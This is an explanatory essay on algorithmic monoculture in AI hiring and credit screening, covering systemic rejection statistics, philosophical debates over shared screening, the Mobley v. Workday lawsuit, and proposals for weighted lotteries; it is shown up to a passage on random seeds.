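# Second chances for applicants when many employers and lenders screen with AI

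## How separate refusals add up

Applicant shopping means applying to several firms for the same kind of opportunity, often after a refusal. Job seekers and people looking for credit do it routinely. Whether it helps them depends on how much the next firm's judgement differs from the last one's, especially at screening, the first stage of selection, which decides whose application goes forward. Many firms now leave much of that stage to software, often bought from the same suppliers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that in May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. If shared software leads firms to turn away the same people, a second application may improve an applicant's chances much less than it seems.

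### What happens to an application

*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a short guide from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual steps. An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system analyses the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An application that scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter reads it. Employers also score psychometric tests, behaviour games, written answers and transcripts of video interviews, according to the ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment practice.

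The vendor pymetrics assesses applicants through online games. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Employers saw applicants as recommended if they scored above 0.5 and not recommended if they scored below it, although some clients preferred finer bands. An average position drew 2,404 applications, too many to read by hand, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a refusal.

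Other systems rank people against each other. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* alleges that the vendor Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success", and that employers typically look only at those near the top. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*.

Most employers who spoke to the UK regulator, the ICO, said that managers reviewed the scores and picked candidates by hand, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower scorers. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score starts with the candidates marked green, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those red rejections as automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. It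 contrasts this manager with a recruiter who goes through every profile, with CVs to hand, before deciding on anyone. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, concludes that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. These employers had volunteered to talk, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is across the economy.

Vendors say that the client is in charge. Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, is defending a US lawsuit over its AI features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its court filings of November 2026, in which Workday argues that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. If so, two employers with the same vendor may still run different screens. Jain, Creel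 and Wilson (2024) write in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that firms ranking candidates with the same underlying model can produce identical outcomes, and that firms with their own versions of it can produce correlated ones.

### Monoculture, polyculture and the baseline

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) introduced the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to cover closely similar algorithms, such as those that firms train on the same data or adapt from the same foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that many firms fit to their own tasks). The opposite is polyculture, in which decision makers evaluate the same applicants with different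 algorithms. Formal work usually defines polyculture more strictly. In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), every applicant has a true value that firms can only estimate. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate, including its errors, while under polyculture each firm makes its own estimate, with errors independent of other firms' errors. Real markets can fall anywhere in between, since rival vendors may well have trained their algorithms on similar data.

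Systemic rejection, sometimes called systemic exclusion, means that every firm a person applied to screened them out. This differs from ending up without a job, since someone rejected at every screen may find work through a friend, and someone who passes a screen may fail the interview. Outcome homogenization means that different decision makers give the same person the same result more often than they would if they decided independently.

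That definition is usually applied against an independence baseline, the systemic rejection rate one would expect if firms kept their refusal rates but decided independently of one another. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this by comparing how often firms X, Y and Z all refuse the same applicant with how often they refuse all three of a randomly chosen trio, one from each firm's applicants. If the firms' refusal rates are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the second figure is r₁ × r₂ × r₃. The 2022 paper divides the observed rate by this product. A ratio of 1 means there is no more systemic rejection than the separate refusal rates imply, and a ratio above 1 counts as homogenization.

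### Ten firms that each refuse half

Suppose that ten firms each refuse half of their applicants, and that everyone applies to all ten.

If the ten firms decide independently and each refuses half its applicants, the chance that all ten refuse the same applicant is ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024.

Now let all ten firms use one deterministic model, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, with the same threshold. The first firm's answer is everyone's answer. Half of the applicants collect ten refusals and the other half collect none. (A model with random draws in it would behave this way only if all the firms also used the same random seed, the number that fixes the draws.)

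Between these extremes lies a case that looks more like ordinary life. Give each person a fixed personal chance of refusal, p, which is the same at every firm. Some people have a p near 0 and others a p near 1, with the population spread evenly between. The firms share nothing and never confer; each makes its own draw with that person's p. Someone with chance p receives k refusals from k firms with probability pᵏ, and averaging this over all values of p gives

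∫₀¹ pᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

For a single firm the formula gives ½, so each firm still refuses half. For ten firms it gives 1/11, or 9.1%.

| | Independent decisions | Fixed personal chance | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from both of 2 firms | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Refusals from all of 5 firms | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Refusals from all of 10 firms | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| After ten refusals, chance of an eleventh | 50% | 91.7% | 100% |

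The bottom row matters most to someone deciding whether to apply again. Its middle figure is 11/12. Out of 1,320 applicants with evenly spread chances, 120 (one in eleven) are refused by all of the first ten firms, and 110 (one in twelve) are refused by all of the first eleven. So 110 of the 120 people with ten refusals are refused again. No one's own chance has changed, but most people with a low p were accepted in earlier rounds, and those left are mostly people whom nearly every firm would turn away.

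The gap from the baseline also grows with the number of applications. With two applications, fixed personal chances produce 1.33 times the systemic rejection that independence would, a difference that a small sample could easily miss. With ten applications, the ratio is about 93. Real data can depart from the baseline too, as the pymetrics applicants' records do, but such a departure reveals little about its cause. The ten firms in the middle column share no vendor, model or data, yet their refusals are still concentrated on the same people.

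### Shared merit and shared error

Two applicants for bookkeeping jobs can have the same personal chance of refusal, p, for different reasons. One cannot reconcile an account, and nine firms in ten detect this, each with its own test. The other keeps excellent books but has a two-column CV, and the software at nine firms in ten garbles the layout and loses the work history. Both have a p of 0.9 and about a 35% chance of ten straight refusals. Their records look the same, although the firms are right to refuse only the first applicant. The mistakes about the second are correlated errors, which are mistakes that different evaluators tend to make about the same people.

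Both kinds occur in practice. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, whom every law firm can justifiably reject. As an example of the other kind, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After one employer after another rejected him, Behm learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on a mental health condition and marked him down for it. The problem can also arise without software. Human hiring managers at different companies often agreed about whom to interview, and the 2022 paper suggests that this was because their companies needed the same things or because the managers had the same social biases.

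More data on refusals would not settle which explanation holds. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any pattern of yes and no results from a group of evaluators, however strongly they agree, can be reproduced by giving applicants hidden chances of refusal, possibly different at each evaluator, and having the evaluators decide independently given those chances. For example, if ten firms share one model that refuses half of the applicants, ten separate firms would produce the same results if those applicants had a refusal chance of 1 at every firm and the rest had a chance of 0. A defender of the firms can therefore always say that each firm judged for itself and some applicants are just weak, though a critic can reply that the hidden trait behind those chances may have nothing to do with ability.

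Jo and colleagues therefore argue that "too much agreement" has no meaning until an analyst says how much agreement to expect. Their experiments concern AI models answering test questions, where models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. Similarly, many employers may refuse the same applicants because those applicants are weak. The independence baseline ignores this possibility and counts agreement caused by any stable difference between applicants as homogenization. If the baseline allowed for differences in applicants' strength, some or all of the excess agreement would disappear. Analysts have to choose between these baselines by judging which differences ought to explain refusals, since data on refusals alone can't settle that question.

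The pymetrics study has this limit because Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicant quality. They say they cannot tell whether the people who received only refusals would have done well in the jobs. Workday uses the same difficulty in its legal defense. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs describe getting a refusal or no reply at 112 employers with a challenged feature switched on, and faring no differently at almost 500 others that had left those features off. This is one side's reading of the evidence, and it is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and an employer with the Workday features off may have screened with something else. But it shows why a long list of refusals cannot establish that a particular algorithm caused them. Establishing that requires knowing how the applicants would have performed, or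 what in their applications the model responded to.

### Quotas and standards

So far, every firm has refused a fixed half of applicants, whatever the others did. That fits some decisions reasonably well but others poorly. A firm applies a standard when everyone above a line passes, and a quota when it has a fixed number of places to fill. The ICO describes what recruiters call "kill questions", yes-or-no items such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. These are a pure standard, because any number of people can answer yes. The ICO also describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 graduate and apprentice roles. This is a quota, so about 99 in 100 will miss out however well they all score. One hiring process can use both, as when an employer lets everyone who scores above 0.5 through the screen and then has six jobs to offer them.

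Independent judgements let more applicants succeed when firms accept everyone who meets a standard, but not when the number of places is fixed. Suppose 1,000 people apply to all ten firms, and half of them meet the standard at each firm. Independent decisions let 999 of them pass somewhere, compared with 500 under one shared model. Now suppose instead that each firm has only 50 places, 500 in all. With a shared ranking, the top half of the applicants fill them. With ten independent rankings, accepting half of the applicants at each firm would give 999 people offers for 500 places. The firms therefore have to raise their cutoffs until only 500 people clear at least one, which leaves 500 without a place, just as the shared ranking does. If the scores are pure chance, this happens when each firm refuses about 93% of applicants (0.933 to the power of ten is roughly one half).

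Peng and Garg include this adjustment in their model, in which firms prefer a filled place to an empty one and applicants prefer any match to none. The same number of people are then matched under monoculture and polyculture, and only who gets matched changes. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a fixed hiring threshold leads to more hires under polyculture only because the example then includes more jobs. Their point applies less to the screening stage, where a firm can read a few more applications without creating a post, or to a lender with money to spare.

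### Four positions

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholars Deborah Hellman and Ifeoma Ajunwa, among others, warn that shared screening shuts people out, because every firm that uses the same algorithm can reject the same applicant. Jain and colleagues want many such decisions to include a weighted lottery, a random selection in which stronger candidates have higher chances, so that the same people do not lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that when the number of jobs is fixed, anyone hired on a later try takes a job that someone else would have had. A fourth argument, from lending, is that independent second opinions let weak applicants through. If nine in ten lenders would rightly refuse a borrower, and the borrower applies to ten that decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is still 65%. The lender that approves the loan suffers the winner's curse,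 which is the loss from approving applicants whom other lenders had reason to refuse.

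## The case that shared screening shuts people out

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason usually does that person no wrong. But they object when many employers reject the same person for the same silly reason, so they have to explain why the number of employers matters.

### One employer's arbitrary rule

Creel and Hellman give the example of a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. Someone in brown laces could call this arbitrary, and Creel and Hellman consider three things the complaint might mean. The first is that the rule was unpredictable. That can be a fair grievance if the employer advertised other criteria and people spent time applying because of them, but then the employer's fault is misleading them. The second is that no rule constrained the decision, which hardly fits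 software, since software applies rules. The third and most promising is that the decision was unreasonable. Creel and Hellman doubt that employers have a general duty to hire in the public's interest or the applicant's, so they take "unreasonable" to mean that the rule served the employer's own aims badly.

Rejecting one good candidate would not prove that a screening method is arbitrary, because every method misjudges some. The applicant would have to show that the evidence favoured a better method. The complaint would then amount to saying that employers owe it to strangers to pursue their own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. By contrast, refusing someone because of race wrongs the applicant even when it would suit the employer's aims, so arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong.

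Readers may find this too generous to employers, particularly when applicants have spent an evening on unpaid tests. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because if one arbitrary refusal does wrong someone, a hundred are easier to condemn.

### The same rule at every employer

Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules that nobody chose, because a model can overfit, meaning that it treats coincidences in its training data as general patterns. Creel and Hellman imagine a data set in which the few graduates of Williams College, a small American college, all happened to have terrible ratings as employees. A model trained on it might then mark down every Williams graduate. If the whole sector uses that model, rather than just one firm, a capable accountant who went to Williams may never get past the first stage anywhere. She may be no better off if firms buy from rival vendors,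 because good data are expensive and vendors that train on the same data can learn the same coincidences.

Creel and Hellman take as a premise that losing access to most of an important field, such as work or credit, seriously harms a person. She may be unable to develop her abilities or direct her own life, or she may end up among the worst off. They think many kinds of moral theory would agree that this harm is serious, but they leave the defence of that premise to others. They argue that a harm this serious needs a justification, even though a single refusal does not. The Williams rule has no justification, since it doesn't even help the firms that use it. An accurate rule has one, because it helps firms find good workers, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough when the exclusion is very wide. They therefore aim their remedies at the repetition of a refusal and treat its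 arbitrariness as secondary.

The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa calls this repetition "algorithmic blackballing". The term comes from clubs where one black ball in the ballot box could keep a candidate out, much as a rejection by one shared model can keep an applicant out at many employers. Cathy O'Neil also treats scale as central. In a passage that Hedden and Raghavan quote, she writes that scale turns harmful models from "local nuisances into tsunami forces".

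O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm makes the argument more vivid, but it is a less clear-cut example than the Williams graduate. Even if only one employer had marked him down for a mental health condition, one could object to that as disability discrimination. Scale explains only why applying elsewhere didn't help him.

### Shared screens as bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, describes the problem using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a narrow place that people must pass through to reach opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects (pervasiveness) and how firmly it bars those who fail (strictness). The extreme case is an imaginary society with one well-rewarded occupation, warrior, and one contest at the age of sixteen to enter it. Giving every child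 the same training would make the contest fairer, but a gifted craftsman would still have no well-rewarded occupation to enter, and a good warrior whose skills the contest missed would have no other way in.

Jain and colleagues argue that screening software is strict, because it often rejects most applicants before any interview, and that it becomes pervasive when many companies buy from the same vendors. They hold that a severe bottleneck should be loosened even when it is legitimate, meaning that the test is accurate and its use has a sound rationale. This goes further than objecting to shared mistakes. It implies that no single ability, or test of one, should control access to most good jobs, though it doesn't oblige anyone to hire a bookkeeper who cannot reconcile an account.

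Jain and colleagues also imagine a society in which a single algorithm decides everyone's prospects, but it gives 99% of people a good life and changes every year, so that a different 1% miss out. They count this as a plurality of opportunity because people who lose once have other chances. Ten separately built models that all favoured the same people would not qualify. Counting vendors is therefore a poor way to measure the problem, and critics of shared screening need evidence about who gets refused and how often.

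### What those refused everywhere could reject

Creel and Hellman's argument leaves it unclear whom the Williams graduate should blame if no single employer wrongs her and each bought the best software it could find. Creel's later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan describe, avoids this problem by judging the system as a whole.

The manuscript draws on philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles permitting it. Contractualists compare individuals' objections to each alternative, and they don't let many small conveniences add up to outweigh one person's heavy burden. A shared algorithm places a heavy burden on people whom every firm screens out. If firms could greatly reduce the number of such people at little cost, those people could reasonably reject the present system, even if every employer had acted in good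 faith. As an alternative, Creel prefers that individual firms randomize.

The argument works only if the alternative reduces systemic rejection rather than moving it to other people. Independent screens easily meet this condition if each firm passes everyone who reaches its standard. If the number of places is fixed, just as many people go without one under either arrangement, and those who miss out under independent screens can object as strongly as those who miss out under a shared one. Creel's case is therefore stronger if getting past a screen is worth something in itself, whoever gets the job.

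### Whether a human reader is a chance worth having

Creel thinks a chance at a job is worth something. By her definition, an applicant has a chance only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a person will consider the application. More people get a chance when firms use different screens, because a shared screen excludes the same people at every firm.

Hedden and Raghavan reply with an analogy from sport. A team that fails to reach the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it had a chance when the season began. Likewise, applicants had a chance while they were writing their applications or working through an interactive test. Hedden and Raghavan concede that getting past a screen can bring encouragement or some interview practice. They also allow that human consideration might be good in itself, a question on which Creel is officially neutral. But someone who gets no interview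 and never learns that a recruiter read her CV has gained little from the reading. They conclude that who gets the jobs matters most.

Hedden and Raghavan are right that being screened out doesn't show that someone never had a chance, but their playoff analogy fits some applicants better than others. A team misses the playoffs by losing games it might have won. The Williams graduate cannot change where she studied, and if a fixed model always lowers her score for it enough to reject her, she had a chance only in the sense that nobody yet knew what the model would do. Hedden and Raghavan themselves distinguish chances that reflect ignorance from objective ones, and suggest that everyone may have an objective chance before applying, but that seems doubtful in her case. The losing team also starts the next season level with its rivals, whereas her next application goes to the same model.

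Another, more practical reply is that a recruiter may notice what the software missed. For example, a two-column CV that the software garbled may turn out to list years of good bookkeeping. Human consideration then matters by the test Hedden and Raghavan prefer, because it can change who is hired. Their analysis cannot be used to estimate how much it matters, because they study a market in which algorithms do all of the hiring.

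How much human review helps applicants probably depends on the reviewer. The manager in the ICO's case study, who glances at the red applications before rejecting them, gives those applicants almost no help. They would get a real second opinion from a recruiter who reads the whole CV and is free to overrule the score. The argument that human review is good in itself therefore looks weak.

### A harm that group statistics can miss

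According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues that the harms of monoculture go beyond discrimination. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* gives the reason that the people a flawed model shuts out need not share a race, sex or other legally protected trait. The model can pass the standard statistical tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals every time.

Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to ten firms, all using one model that refuses half of each group. Men and women pass at equal rates at every firm, so an audit that compares the groups finds no disparity. But all ten firms refuse the same 250 men and 250 women. If the firms had made independent decisions at the same refusal rates, nearly all of these 500 people would have passed at least one firm's screening, and the audit would have produced the same figures.

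Creel and Hellman say they care about even one person whom every firm keeps misjudging, an "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who suffers without deserving it. They accept that many victims will belong to disadvantaged groups, because seemingly arbitrary features often correlate with protected traits. Audits may miss small groups that combine several such traits. An objection to discrimination already covers those cases, but Creel and Hellman claim that some people would still have a complaint after all of them had been put right.

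### What anti-discrimination law covers

US law mostly compares outcomes between groups. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, even if it didn't intend that effect. Plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and identify the practice that caused it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, uses a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer is at legal risk, though it can defend the screen as a business necessity.

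These comparisons usually cover one employer or position. In the example of the 500 men and 500 women, the ratio is 1 at every firm. The bookkeeper with the two-column CV would also have no disparate-impact claim, no matter how many firms rejected him, unless the layout problem disproportionately affected a protected group.

In the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with different employers through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One application was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements mirrored those of the contract role he already held there. Another was rejected at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

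Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She compared Mobley's record to an ordinary case in which over a hundred qualified applicants with his protected traits all failed at one employer. She found his situation more compelling because the refusals came from many employers in several industries. Lin thus treated refusals across a market as possible evidence of a disparity between groups, not as a wrong in their own right. She was deciding only whether the allegations, taken as true, were plausible enough for the case to continue.

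Lin also held that the federal statutes, which cover "any agent" of an employer, can apply to a software company to which employers have delegated the job of rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets would not qualify, even if an employer used one to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet is not involved in deciding whom to hire. Lin asked Workday to consider a vendor that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. Without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency.

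A shared vendor lets applicants sue one defendant over refusals from many firms. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's point in favour of monoculture that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than on many.

### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed other older applicants to join Mobley's age claim. Four more plaintiffs over forty had already joined him. Differences in the applicants' qualifications did not matter at that stage. According to the law firm Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, the court held that they shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". This is close to Creel's idea that losing the chance to be considered harms even someone who would not have got the job. In law,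 however, the unequal footing must come from a protected trait, in this case age.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also defend nationwide claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that it acted from its headquarters there (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. This weakens the federal age claim, but Lin has let it proceed.

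The plaintiffs now want to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. In effect, Workday denies that its customers use the same screening. The plaintiffs need a common practice to sue together, so the court may have to consider how much of the screening was shared. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

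The plaintiffs suing the vendor Eightfold rely instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. If the law covers applicant scores, applicants could correct false facts in their reports without belonging to any particular group. It would help less when the facts are right but the score is still a bad judgement. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, do not apply until December 2027. Those duties cover how companies build and use each system, but do not limit how many employers may rely on the same one.

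Creel and Hellman would go further and make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring or lending. They admit that this might not be enough if the remaining vendors trained on the same data. Jain and colleagues want the EEOC to collect records of who gets refused across a whole sector, because no employer can see its competitors' decisions. A firm that rejects people with gaps in their work history may not know that every other firm also rejects them, including those who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this guidance was later deleted.

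## The case for each firm randomizing its decisions

Creel and Hellman's ban on dominant algorithms would need a new law, but a firm could start randomizing on its own with the software it already has. Jain and colleagues argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that organisations without enough jobs, medicines or training places for everyone should often allocate them by weighted lottery. Some schools and medical faculties have already picked students by lottery, and health services have rationed COVID-19 treatments that way.

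Jain and colleagues give two reasons for each firm to randomize its decisions. First, people with a claim to something scarce should have some chance of getting it, even if others have stronger claims. Second, scores are uncertain, so when many firms always take the top scorers, they can all misjudge the same people.

### Claims and chances

The idea of a claim comes from the philosopher John Broome. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that a claim is a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Need, merit or a debt of gratitude can create one. For Broome, fairness concerns only how claimants fare relative to one another. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, perfect fairness would mean giving it to neither, which would waste it. Tossing a coin is the next best thing because it gives the patients equal chances, though not equal outcomes.

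When claims are unequal, Broome wants people's chances to match the strength of their claims. In an example from Segal's *Fair Bias* (2004), one person would gain 30 units of well-being from a good and another would gain 15, so their chances should be two-thirds and one-third. Jain and colleagues turn Broome's view into two conditions. Stronger claims must get higher chances, and stronger claims must not completely override weaker ones. Ordinary screening breaks both conditions, since everyone below the cutoff has the same chance of zero, no matter how close they came. A plain lottery breaks the first because it gives every candidate the same chance.

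Applicants may not have claims of this kind on a private employer. Creel and Hellman doubted that employers have a general duty to hire in the applicant's interest, though Creel also helped develop the lottery proposal. The two positions are compatible if a claim arises only once a firm has a job to fill. Jain and colleagues argue that the best candidate has no claim to work at a company with no openings but may have one, based on merit, when a job comes up. Readers who think applicants have no such claims can still accept the argument about repeated mistakes.

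### How the lottery works

Suppose that a firm has *n* applicants and *k* places, and that each applicant *i* has a score *cᵢ* between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim. Jain and colleagues propose an "iterative weighted selection". The firm draws one person per round, without putting anyone back, until it has filled all *k* places. In each round, a person's chance is their own score divided by the total score of everyone still waiting:

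*wᵢ,ₜ = cᵢ / Cₜ*

Here *t* is the round and *Cₜ* is the total for that round.

For example, three applicants with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compete for two interviews. A ranking would always choose the first two. In the lottery, their chances of being drawn first are 50%, 30% and 20%, and their chances of getting an interview in either round are 83.9%, 67.5% and 48.6%. The chances of an interview are proportionally closer together than the scores because the strongest applicant leaves the draw after winning a place.

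To measure the effect across several firms, Jain and colleagues use the systemic exclusion rate (SER), their name for the systemic rejection rate. With *m* decision makers, it is

SER = 𝔼ᵢ [ ∏ⱼ 𝟙(*oᵢ*⁽ʲ⁾ = 0) ], with *j* running from 1 to *m*.

The outcome *oᵢ*⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 if decision maker *j* accepts person *i* and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term 𝟙 is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, so the product is 1 only for someone whom every decision maker refused. Averaging over all applicants gives the share who were refused by every decision maker.

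Suppose that 1,000 people apply to four firms, and each firm offers 250 interviews. If every firm picks the same top 250, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each firm holds its own unweighted lottery, that share falls to 0.75 to the power of four, or 31.6%. Separate lotteries weighted by shared scores would give a share between the two. The firms offer 1,000 interviews in every case, but the unweighted lotteries spread them over about 684 people rather than 250.

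Jain and colleagues expect the rate to fall if it starts high enough and many people have similarly strong claims. A lottery helps less where firms already refuse different people. They also expect lotteries to help over time, because a first job strengthens a person's next application and an early refusal can lead to more refusals. In their simplified example, this longer-term benefit appears if each success improves a person's later prospects enough.

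### What it costs in accuracy

An employer that sometimes passes over its top scorers will usually make some worse choices. Jain and colleagues measure this loss of accuracy by the share of selected people who prove worth selecting, such as interviewees who go on to be hired. They simulated groups of 1,000 people under five distributions of claims and gave each decision maker a slightly noisy view of those claims. The full lottery substantially reduced systemic rejection under all five distributions, but the loss of accuracy grew as places became scarcer.

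A full lottery can also produce results that look unfair. Adapting an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker, Jain and colleagues imagine one patient with a 99% chance of surviving a kidney transplant and another with a 1% chance. It would be hard to defend a draw that gave the kidney to the second patient. They therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which the top candidates get places outright and only those near the cutoff enter the draw. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, a firm might accept the top 125, hold a weighted draw among the next 250 for the other 125 places, and reject the remaining 625.

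In the simulations, combining ranking with a lottery in this way reduced the expected share of good choices by less than 0.05 at every selection rate. When claims followed a bell curve and firms selected a quarter of applicants, the loss was about 2%. At that level of loss, the best mix of ranking and lottery cut systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two decision makers.

Randomizing helps only applicants near the cutoff. If every firm ranks applicants with the same model, the bottom 625 in the example still have no chance at any firm. The bookkeeper would gain nothing if the software garbled his two-column CV so badly that he ranked among them.

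Jain and colleagues then tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, where the strength of people's claims had to be predicted. The task was to offer help to the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. About 44% of all people in the data were out of work that long. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the share was 63.3%, averaged over three types of model, so more than a third of the places went to people who were out of work for less than a year. Drawing lots for half the places near the cutoff lowered the 63.3% share by only 0.8 percentage points.

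They also tried randomizing only among people on whom the models disagreed. They trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many models had put them there. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, 32% of the places went into the lottery, yet the success rate fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. When the same share of places was instead allocated by lottery among people near the cutoff, the rate fell to 63.7%. Single decision trees disagreed more, so 74% of the places went into the lottery, and the success rate fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

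These results suggest that a modest lottery can make decisions only slightly worse, although they come from public benefits rather than hiring. The measure also counts every good choice equally, but an employer that values one brilliant engineer as much as ten competent ones could lose much more by passing over its top scorer.

### Other sources of variety

Creel and Hellman suggested adding randomness in another way, by choosing at random among models that perform about equally well. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models choose different people. The models selected people with chronic illnesses for a care programme, using data that imitated patient records from a large hospital. They produced sets of near-equal models in four ways, such as changing the training data or its order.

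Two selections made by these models typically gave the same patient the same result about 95% of the time. Two selections drawn from all possible selections with just as many qualified patients agreed only about 75% of the time. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not chosen by any model in the set. One reason is that the models were trained on the same measurements, so when one model rated a patient poorly, the others usually did too.

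A firm with 25 qualified applicants for ten jobs could fill them in more than 3.2 million equally good ways. But it doesn't know in advance who is qualified, so it can't simply pick one of these selections. A practical alternative is a lottery among applicants near the cutoff. In the hospital data, Jain and colleagues filled three-quarters of the places by rank and the rest by lottery, and the share of qualified patients fell by between almost zero and two percentage points.

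Human reviewers also vary, and judges given the same case often disagree. In their 2024 proposal, Jain and colleagues still prefer a deliberate lottery to this variation, because social biases can concentrate human mistakes on the same marginalised groups.

### One shared model, many draws

At present, a second application to the same model often gives an applicant no new draw at all, because hiring algorithms such as those that Bommasani and colleagues studied are deterministic. Suppose instead that a shared model gives each person a probability *p* of passing, and that every firm makes its own draw. The chance of passing at least once in *k* applications is then

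1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Chance of passing each screen (*p*) | 1 application | 5 applications | 10 applications | 20 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Separate draws can therefore give applicants second chances even when every firm buys the same model. If the values of *p* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one applicant in eleven, rather than one in two, fails at all ten firms, as in the earlier example with fixed personal chances.

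The draws do not correct errors in *p*. Suppose the bookkeeper deserves a *p* of 0.5, but the software's trouble with his CV lowers it to 0.05. His chance of passing at least one of ten screens falls from 99.9% to 40%, and he needs 14 applications to have a better than even chance of passing one. If the mistake lowers his *p* to zero, further applications are useless. Randomizing therefore helps applicants the shared model is uncertain about more than those to whom it wrongly gives a *p* near zero.

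### Where the random number comes from

All of this assumes the firms' draws are separate, which depends on how each firm makes its random seed. For someone with a *p* of 0.2, software can turn the seed into a number between 0 and 1 and let the person through if the number is below 0.2.

If the seed comes only from the applicant's identity, such as a verified email address, every firm with the same model and scheme gets the same number. The applicant then has a 20% chance of passing at all of these firms and otherwise fails at all of them. Applying elsewhere among them wouldn't help, even though each firm could truthfully say that it randomizes.

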